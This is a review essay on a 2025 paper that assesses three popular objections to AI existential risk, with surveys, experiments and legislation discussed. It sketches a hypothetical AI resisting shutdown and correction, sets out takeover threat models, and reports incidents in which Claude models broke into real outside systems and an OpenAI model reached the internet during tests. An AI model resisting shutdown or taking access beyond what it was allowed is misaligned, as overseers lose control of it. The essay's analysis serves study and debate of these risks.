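# "Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk" (Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and others, 2025)

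## What the paper set out to do, and how it has been received

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will bring about the end of humanity. Those who take it seriously include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate. Others think the worry is misplaced, and have mostly said so in newspapers, interviews and blog posts. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrote three of their objections as formal arguments and asked whether each gives a good reason to worry less. They concluded that each objection has some merit, but that none is a compelling reason to deprioritise the risk.

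The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The Argument from Human Frailty is that correcting ordinary human failings would be enough to deal with the danger. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it is too late.

The seven authors are philosophers and AI policy researchers, most of them affiliated with KU Leuven in Belgium. Risto Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, discussed in the paper, calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The authors declare no competing interests. They posted a preprint in January 2025. *Ethics and Information Technology* published the paper online on 25 November 2025 and in print in March 2026, as article 7 of volume 28(1). The print version should be cited as Swoboda, Uuk and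 colleagues (2026). The journal version has the same abstract as the preprint, but its reference list adds a 2025 report from RAND, an American research institute, and drops a 2024 article by Renan Chaves de Lima and colleagues on AI and biological threats. The journal text is behind a paywall, so the premises and quotations in this report follow the preprint.

### Extinction, and two ways of getting there

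People on both sides of this debate use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" as if the words meant the same thing. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence, and that Yoshua Bengio, who shares Hinton's worry about existential risk, treats all three adjectives as synonyms. They therefore use "existential risk" to mean only the risk of human extinction. They set aside the philosopher Toby Ord's wider definition, which also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia from which nobody can recover, because most of the discussion is about extinction.

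The paper's definition leaves out disempowerment that people survive. The paper lists Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI among the works about extinction, but Carlsmith builds the argument around disempowerment. In the version that Thorstad (2026) reproduces in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the last two premises are that misaligned systems will fully disempower humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Both could be true with billions of people still alive, so a reader who is sure that AI will never kill everyone still has disempowerment to worry about.

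AI could lead to extinction through accident or misuse, with biological and chemical weapons as the main concern. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed how easily someone could turn an AI system for designing medicines into one that proposes thousands of chemical warfare agents. Language models may spread expert knowledge about pathogens while gene synthesis gets cheaper, so small groups could become able to build weapons that once only states could build. None of this requires AI smarter than people. But Swoboda and colleagues don't argue that such a weapon would kill everyone rather than a great many people.

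The other way, which they call the more prominent concern in the literature, is misalignment: an AI pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. Here the usual assumption is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs about as well as humans across a wide range of tasks, or else superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The reasoning goes like this:

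1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then tried to eat.
2. Whatever its final goal, an AI will probably adopt some instrumental goals, meaning goals that help with almost any other: staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming more capable, keeping its final goal unchanged. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.
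3. An AI that can improve itself may also get better at improving itself, and so leave human intelligence behind in a short time. I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965.
4. People notice that the AI is not doing what they meant, and they try to shut it down or change its goals. It resists, because either would keep it from its final goal.
5. If it is superintelligent by then, it can anticipate and counter whatever people try, and they are very unlikely to regain control.

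The authors offer this as a rough sketch, and it ends at loss of control. Concluding that extinction would follow requires a further premise about what the AI would do next, which they discuss only briefly.

### Is the scholarly debate really one-sided?

Swoboda and colleagues wrote the paper to correct what they see as an imbalance: scholars make the case for existential risk in books and journals, while the case against it gets plenty of media coverage but, with one exception they name, "hardly any scholarly publications" that develop it rigorously.

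That exception is Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, who reduce the standard argument for the risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. Müller and Cannon find each premise plausible on some reading, but object that the two readings use "intelligence" in different senses, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise relies on general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, which would let a machine get out of our control. But humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so presumably such a machine could too. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the skill of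 reaching a given goal, but a chess program has plenty of that and isn't a threat. One could reply that a machine able to reconsider its goals might still settle on terrible ones, but Müller and Cannon think it would take substantial new arguments to defend orthogonality for general intelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues do not cite *Against the singularity hypothesis*, in which Thorstad (2024) argues directly against the intelligence explosion, although it came out in *Philosophical Studies* eight months before their preprint. They do cite Thorstad's blog as a source for the Distraction Argument. Thorstad objects to the growth rates that an intelligence explosion assumes. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine needs 7.5 months to become twice as intelligent, but after 17.9 months it is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the curve heads to infinity at month 18. The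 model assumes that improvement gets easier as the machine gets smarter, but Thorstad thinks research usually gets harder as it progresses. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity from 1971 to 2014, but only because huge increases in labour and capital made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

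This evidence about drugs and chips doesn't settle what happens once AI systems do AI research. *Rebooting the singularity*, which defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical criticism, places the start of rapid progress at that point. Thorstad also allows that one could argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion. That argument would have to explain how a less powerful machine could destroy humanity, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe.

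In the 2026 article, Thorstad argues that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence conflates two claims. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Thorstad could use money for many goals but doesn't rob banks to get it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. A catastrophe would also require agents to want so much power that humanity would be permanently disempowered, and few humans want anything like that.

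In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the argument a mathematical basis. They considered an agent that can move between states, each with a reward, and every possible way of rearranging those rewards among the states. They proved that if one state opens up all the futures that another does, after relabelling states where necessary, then it is the more powerful position in at least as many arrangements as the other. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so agents will tend to avoid it. Thorstad responds with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states (counting sheep, for example) that an agent can roam but never leave. By the same theorem, agents would tend to enter Dreamland. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting arrangements is a poor guide to what a trained agent will pursue.

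Thorstad is less convincing about training. To show that language models understand what people mean, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it sensibly refused. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with a real task and the means to carry it out.

Thorstad also mentions the scholarly sceptics Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022); Dmitri Gallow, who doubts that anyone can derive dangerous power-seeking from minimal assumptions about AI systems' goals; and Adam Bales, who argues that human disempowerment, in several senses of the word, could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse a two-premise argument for the threat in *AI Survival Stories*, and the journal *Philosophy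 of AI* issued a call for replies. Some careful scepticism has also appeared outside journals and newspapers. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), published on the website of the research group AI Impacts, looks for weaknesses in the argument premise by premise.

For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic publications, for work on existential risk from AI. The search, on 27 September 2024, returned 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that barely touched the subject, they had 81 left, and at least two of the three authors read each one. They found bold claims with too little support, including precise probabilities for unprecedented events and the assumption that machines will become conscious more or less as a matter of course. They also found almost no discussion of the chips, money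 and politics on which any such machine would depend. They write that critical voices "seem to publish elsewhere", though they count Thorstad among a few exceptions.

If Bareis and colleagues are right, critics are indeed scarce in the indexed journals, but the case *for* existential risk has not had the rigorous treatment that Swoboda and colleagues say it has. There are two reasons for caution about their review. Bareis and colleagues don't count how many of the 81 papers make unsupported claims and rely on phrases like "a considerable proportion". Their search terms also included "rogue AI" and "human extinction", which people who find such talk silly may well avoid.

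The asymmetry is probably real for the three arguments in the paper but overstated for scepticism in general. Scholarly sceptics mostly attack the five steps from hard-to-specify goals to loss of control, which the popular arguments mostly don't dispute. Someone who believes the Checkpoints argument, for example, can grant that a superintelligence might have hostile goals. So Swoboda and colleagues could be right about all three popular arguments, and the case for existential risk could still fail at instrumental convergence or the intelligence explosion. They describe those steps but don't defend them at any length.

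### Putting loose arguments into premises

Swoboda and colleagues read editorials, interviews and blog posts, picked out a recurring line of thought and restated it as premises and a conclusion, which opinion pieces rarely do themselves. They then assessed whether the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, and whether it is sound, meaning that it is valid and the premises are also true. This is valuable in a debate conducted largely in slogans, because readers can then check a vague complaint piece by piece.

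The authors say that they are "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and that they ascribe the premises to no one, so the paper doesn't refute any named critic. If Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who regards the extinction narrative as a diversion, would reject one of the premises, then objections to that premise don't count against Gebru's view. The formal version of an argument may also be weaker than the best version available, so a fault that the authors find in a premise may come from how they drafted it. Müller and Cannon faced a similar problem when they reduced the case for AI risk to two premises, but they tied both to quotations from its proponents and looked for a reading on which each was true.

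The selection of arguments is also a judgement call. Swoboda and colleagues chose the three that they "believe to be the most popular", without a count or a documented search. Their introduction quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who told *El País* that the focus on extinction takes attention from more important things, and that a superintelligent system would care about our values. The first claim fits the Distraction Argument. The second is a popular argument that resembles Müller and Cannon's objection, and the paper has no section on it, although if true it would weaken the case for existential risk far more than the first.

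The authors concede much of this. They note at the start that other arguments exist, and write in the conclusion that their reconstructions "may not fully capture the nuanced positions of individual critics". They invite other scholars to challenge or refine the three arguments, or to propose new ones.

### Reception

Hardly anyone seems to have taken up the invitation so far. Crossref, a registry that tracks citations between scholarly publications, listed none for the article in March 2026, and no review or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Thorstad's June 2026 article discusses one of the five steps but does not cite the paper. This is weak evidence of how the paper has been received, because the journal version had been online for about four months in March and philosophers are slow to answer one another in print.

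## The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

On 30 May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signatories included Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. The following month the editors of *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes their complaint that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". They also thought this image pushes nations into a race to develop AI, including AI weapons, and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate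 the discussion.

Timnit Gebru had made a similar complaint in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited a paper she had written with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but Fox Business quoted them as saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these (*Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, they trace the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and ask regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

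According to Swoboda and colleagues, David Thorstad argued in a March 2024 blog post that companies use talk of existential risk to look safety-minded and so reduce the pressure on them over the harms they cause now. He also argued that political leaders use it to draw attention away from their own failure to deal with those harms.

The science writer Philip Ball later made the version of this argument that is hardest to dismiss. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that many people who predict doom mean it, including an Anthropic engineer who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10% or more. He argues that even sincere warnings can obscure fraud, deepfakes and copyright violation, and can work as advertising, since a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. They can also put the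 blame in the wrong place. When an OpenAI model that was supposed to be in a sealed test got into the data platform Hugging Face, many reports said that it had "gone rogue". Melanie Mitchell's explanation was that OpenAI had run the test with the usual safeguards off and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

### Four effects and a link

Swoboda and colleagues turn all this into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

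1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future developments.

The second premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

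The argument is valid but very easy to rebut, because the first premise asserts all four effects and disproving any one of them disproves the premise. A defender of the argument could instead say that any one of the effects would be enough to distract people. The first premise would then require only one effect to be real, but the second would have to hold for each effect on its own. In practice, "Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk" also tests something close to this version, because it considers whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from current harms.

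The list of four effects also doesn't quite cover a complaint that Ball and Gebru both make, which is that talk of autonomous machines lets companies avoid responsibility for their own decisions. That could happen without any change in investment or legislation.

### Do the effects exist?

Funding for generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and rapid development then made people worry. They also point out that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

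The timing favours the paper's argument, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the open letters followed the next spring. But ChatGPT could have started the boom and doomsday talk could have added to it, and nobody seems to have tried to separate the two effects. The paper also notes that not all of the discourse depicts an all-powerful machine, citing the article by Chaves de Lima and colleagues on biological threats. This point is weaker, because one sober article tells us little about how more dramatic warnings affect investors.

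Swoboda and others respond to the worry about executives' influence by noting that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the 2023 statement. But a list of people who agreed with one sentence doesn't show who has access to ministers. Their better point is that executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing down risks. AI executives already have money and power, so talk of extinction isn't needed to explain their prominence.

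Both sides can use the tobacco comparison. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. On this account, AI executives have a new strategy of talking up a future danger so that present harms look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it. Kayser-Bril adds that even the nuclear industry never tried this. But if no other industry has ever thought that frightening the public was good for business, that is a reason to suspect that some AI executives are simply frightened. Swoboda and colleagues call the strategy risky for a company, because a worried public is likely to want more regulation now.

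The paper's evidence that companies do not frame the debate around the future is the weakest in this part of its argument. One example is Google's response in February 2024 to biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. But a company that fixes an embarrassing product may still prefer to talk to legislators about superintelligence. In the other example, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's staff agreements kept them from reporting safety risks. The authors infer that OpenAI wanted to restrict discussion of all harms. But a company could suppress awkward details about its own systems while speaking freely about risk in the abstract, which is roughly what the critics accuse it of. The authors allow that framing the debate around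 the future would distract people somewhat if the framing was very abstract, dealt only with systems that don't exist and explicitly played down current harms.

### What legislators did

The fourth effect is the easiest to check against public records. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. They also note that in September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Newsom worried about the burden on the state's AI companies and objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive.

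Some of this went out of date almost at once, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the same month the preprint appeared. The revocation doesn't support the Distraction Argument. The order had also required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, so revoking it weakened protections against both present harms and existential risk.

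California is a more awkward case for the paper's argument. In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, so it is no longer true that politicians are declining to legislate for future dangers.

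But lawmakers have kept legislating against present harms. Two weeks after SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In May 2025, Trump had signed the Take It Down Act against intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. So the fourth effect now partly exists, but the distraction it was supposed to cause is hard to see. It could still be there, because we can't tell from a list of laws how many more would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

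Kayser-Bril thinks the damage is visible in Europe. The European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had written. According to Kayser-Bril, within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

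This is a specific claim about cause and effect, which most critics don't offer. But it rests on the order of events, and companies facing a costly law had plenty of reasons to lobby against it and other arguments to use. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 still bans some present-day uses, such as social scoring, and regulates AI in hiring and credit. Policymakers had also moved away from their focus on extinction by the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

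### Measuring distraction

For evidence on attention in general, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a blog post of December 2023 by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance. Grunewald looked at five things:

- **Policy.** Biden's order covered present harms at length. The UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 leaned the other way, with three of its four roundtables on risk devoted to subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but thought it natural for an international meeting to discuss global dangers.
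- **Searches.** Google searches for AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose during and after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023. In a simple statistical model, more interest in existential risk went with less interest in copyright and more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.
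- **Followers.** Prominent critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.
- **Funding.** The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept making grants to groups that work on present harms, and ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work.
- **The environment.** Concern about climate change doesn't obviously seem to have made people neglect air pollution, although Grunewald found this comparison less reassuring than others had.

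This was sensible when both sides were mostly asserting their answers. But the data cover only one year, which is now past, and the search model assumes that nothing unmeasured drives interest in both subjects, which Grunewald admitted was false. Swoboda and colleagues cite the work as suggestive evidence that a focus on existential risk can *amplify* attention to other risks, but it supports that claim less than they suggest. Most of the effects are near zero, which is a reason to doubt that extinction talk does much harm, but only a slight reason to think that it helps.

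*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025, provides better evidence. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and hypotheses registered in advance. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

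Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. Study 1 measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so Study 2 measured those two separately, and Study 3 measured all three. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings (the coefficient β), with P values adjusted for the large number of hypotheses in brackets.

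| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (0.00) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (0.00) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
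| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, the estimated effects on ratings of those harms should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just misses the usual 0.05 threshold after adjustment. Study 3 was larger and found a small, non-significant rise, so the drop in Study 2 was probably noise. Some doubt remains because half of the Study 2 participants were British, while Study 3 had no British participants.

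People in every group in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because the existential harms include the end of civilisation. Perhaps they did not take the existential statements literally, or perhaps a ten-point scale was too coarse to show the difference.

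These experiments are strong evidence against one version of the Distraction Argument, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias and misinformation. But survey respondents can rate both kinds of harm highly without choosing between them, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors, legislators or funders, the people the *Nature* editors and Thorstad were worried about. The experiments also can't show what years of coverage do, because participants read five headlines once. Still, the study is the most direct test available, and it is a pity that the journal version of *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which came out seven months later, doesn't cite it.

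### Would distraction be a reason to worry less?

Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument "largely unsupported", but they concede that the four effects could cause some distraction, even if it isn't significant. Someone worried about today's AI might want to spend money on cleaning bias and toxic material out of training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless. The conclusion of the reconstructed argument is only that the discourse distracts from addressing real harms, with no amount specified. If some distraction is enough, the conclusion may well be true.

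Sensible people hold roughly this weaker view. AlgorithmWatch, the campaign group where Kayser-Bril is head of journalism, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the sole focus. It also objects to the "outsized resources" that it thinks go to longtermism and effective altruism, two schools of thought that have done much to promote concern about existential risk. One can accept both objections and still want a good deal of work on extinction risk.

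The reconstruction also omits a premise the objection needs, which is that present harms deserve attention more than extinction does. Even if talk of extinction takes a lot of attention from present harms, it doesn't follow that people should talk or worry about extinction less. News of an approaching hurricane rightly distracts people from potholes. Whether the missing premise is true depends on how likely extinction is.

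Price, a philosopher, makes this point against the *Nature* editors. The worse a possible outcome is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, a rule Price shortens to "big bang, low bar". Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the real figure was nearer 1 in 100. Price suggests that with eight billion lives at stake, the acceptable risk should be lower than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which is about 1 in 10 million. So those who want to set the worry aside carry a much heavier burden of proof than those who raise it, and Price thinks the editors lacked the expertise to meet it.

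An obvious objection is that this rule would let anyone halt anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the rule has to rely on expert judgement, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi mention, the median estimate was 5% for outcomes such as human extinction. Ball would not accept this, because Ball thinks that such numbers have no basis and that working in the industry makes people *less* reliable judges of it. But showing that 5% is a guess would not be enough. Price's rule still applies when the probability is unknown, unless there is some positive reason to think it is minuscule.

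*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) first argues that nobody has observed an AI that keeps improving itself without human direction, and only then calls existential risk an ideological distraction from the concentration of wealth and computing power in a few companies. That is the right order in which to argue, although a survey of what AI had not done by November 2025 goes out of date quickly. The charge of distraction has some force when it follows an argument of this kind. Otherwise, Price's reply seems to me to be enough, whatever the surveys and search data show.

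Some people who worry about extinction suspect that the dispute is really about influence. Nobody says that talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption, because the same reformers usually care about both. In AI, the people worried about extinction and the people worried about present harms are largely separate groups. If governments act on extinction risk, those who warned about it and their causes gain influence, while those who dismissed it and their causes lose some. This would explain why the argument is so bitter when the measurable trade-offs look so small. But someone convinced that the danger is imaginary will think a minister's time spent on it is wasted whoever gets the credit, and only evidence about the danger itself is likely to change that person's mind.

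## The argument that correcting human failings is enough

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with careless, ignorant or malicious people, so ordinary measures against these failings will also prevent a catastrophe. Someone who accepts this can take the dangers of AI seriously and still think that studying superintelligence or AI takeover is a waste of money. When the 2023 extinction statement came out, the roboticist Noel Sharkey blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND thought that a disaster might come slowly, as existing problems got worse. Swoboda and colleagues build the argument from remarks like these.

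The paper defines a frailty as a limitation that comes from what people are typically like. It can be physical (slow reactions, poor stamina), mental (limited knowledge, bias, forgetfulness) or moral (selfishness, recklessness, weakness of will), and organisations and communities have collective frailties too. Any of these can cause harm when people design, use or regulate AI. Engineers may be careless about training data, users may trust a system with tasks it can't do, and legislators may put their party's interests first. The paper also counts a failure to align an AI's values with people's as a frailty in design, which later creates a problem for the argument.

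### The argument in premises

1. AI poses an existential risk only if some human frailty is present.
2. If so, people can minimise or mitigate the risk by minimising or mitigating the relevant frailties.
3. So people can minimise or mitigate the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to correct these frailties that have nothing to do with existential risk.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios involving AGI, superintelligence or AI takeover.

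The conclusion is that there is little need to do so. The argument is valid because statement 3 follows from 1 and 2, and the conclusion follows from 3, 4 and 5. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject 1, 2, 4 or 5.

The argument could mean that correcting human failings would either mitigate the risk of extinction or minimise it, and Swoboda and colleagues don't separate these two readings. If correcting them would only mitigate the risk, making extinction somewhat less likely, premise 2 is easy to accept, but premise 5 fails because the remaining risk could still be well worth working on. If correcting them would minimise the risk, reducing it to almost nothing, premise 5 looks much more plausible, but premise 2 becomes a very bold claim.

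### Why not do both?

Their first objection is to premise 5. A good reason to work on human failings isn't a reason to work only on them, and a defender of the argument would have to explain why we can't also put some money into AI existential risk. The defender might say that doing both costs too much, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would need evidence. They add that we may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

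This seems right, and premise 4 has a similar problem that the paper doesn't discuss. The paper calls the premise independently plausible because fields such as technology ethics already exist. But ordinary reasons may justify only an ordinary amount of care. A company that wants to avoid an embarrassing accident might pay for one safety check when the chance of extinction would justify ten. If Price is right that worse outcomes call for lower tolerances, the reasons we already have for correcting human failings probably won't lead us to take enough care.

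### Is every failing a human failing?

Premise 1 faces a dilemma. Suppose first that "human frailty" means something fairly specific, like recklessness or greed. Swoboda and colleagues offer a counterexample in which several researchers work independently and none does anything blameworthy, but their results turn out to be dangerous when combined. Progress might also come from AI systems, or from people and AI systems working together, in which case human frailty would not directly explain every bad decision.

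A defender can reply that it is a human frailty to combine results without thinking about the risks, or to carelessly hand research over to machines. This is fair, especially since the paper's definition of frailty includes lack of foresight and collective failings. But if the defender gives the same reply to every counterexample, any harm from any technology will count as human frailty once we trace the decisions back far enough. Premise 1 would then be true, but we couldn't use it to decide what to do.

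To make the argument useful again, its defender has to say which human frailties to correct and how. The paper's broad definition of frailty damages the argument more than Swoboda et al. point out. If failing to align an AI is a human frailty, then correcting human frailty includes alignment research, and much of that research is about the scenarios that, according to the argument's conclusion, we shouldn't spend money on.

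### One chance, and failings nobody can fix

People usually deal with their failings by making mistakes and learning from them. Swoboda and colleagues object that this may not work for superintelligence, because if it poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. They say the argument treats AI as just another technology. Their objection will persuade only someone who already accepts that superintelligence poses such a risk, and it assumes that no smaller failure will give useful warning first. But defenders of the argument don't address whether superintelligence is dangerous, so they can't simply assume that there will be time to learn.

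They also worry that some frailties are beyond repair, and cite work arguing that people aren't capable of adequately monitoring or managing the risks of AGI. They present this as a general concern about the argument, but its real target is premise 2. Even if every catastrophe required a human failing, we couldn't prevent catastrophes by correcting failings that nobody can correct. (Fires need oxygen, but fire brigades don't try to remove it from the city.)

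As evidence that people judge the risk poorly, Swoboda and colleagues cite the disagreement between Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, who thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero. They argue that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong, which casts doubt on humanity's ability to identify the danger and deal with it.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to about 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI. The table shows average agreement with four of the statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

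| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

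Field found two clusters of respondents, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group tended to know less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

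Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. That would support the Argument from Human Frailty, because ignorance is one of the easier frailties to fix. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, and most of the safety researchers in the survey came from the fellowship programme that funded it. The response rate was 10%, so the percentages may not hold for the field as a whole.

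Field also had participants read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Participants' opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, but the result is not encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct expert judgement with better information. Unfamiliarity also can't explain LeCun's views, since he has argued about these ideas in public for years.

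The survey suggests that Hinton and LeCun hold views at the extremes. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, which is a sensible combination. Respondents still disagree enough to support the paper's case for doubting human judgement. But that doubt applies equally to the people who would study takeover scenarios, so it is a better argument for caution, such as slowing development down, than for any particular research programme.

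### A test case from 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had asked the models to find a piece of hidden information and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed the open connection, and the instructions set no limits on which systems the models could attack. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to these human errors. In July 2026, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) classed the three cases known at the time as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which supports the argument.

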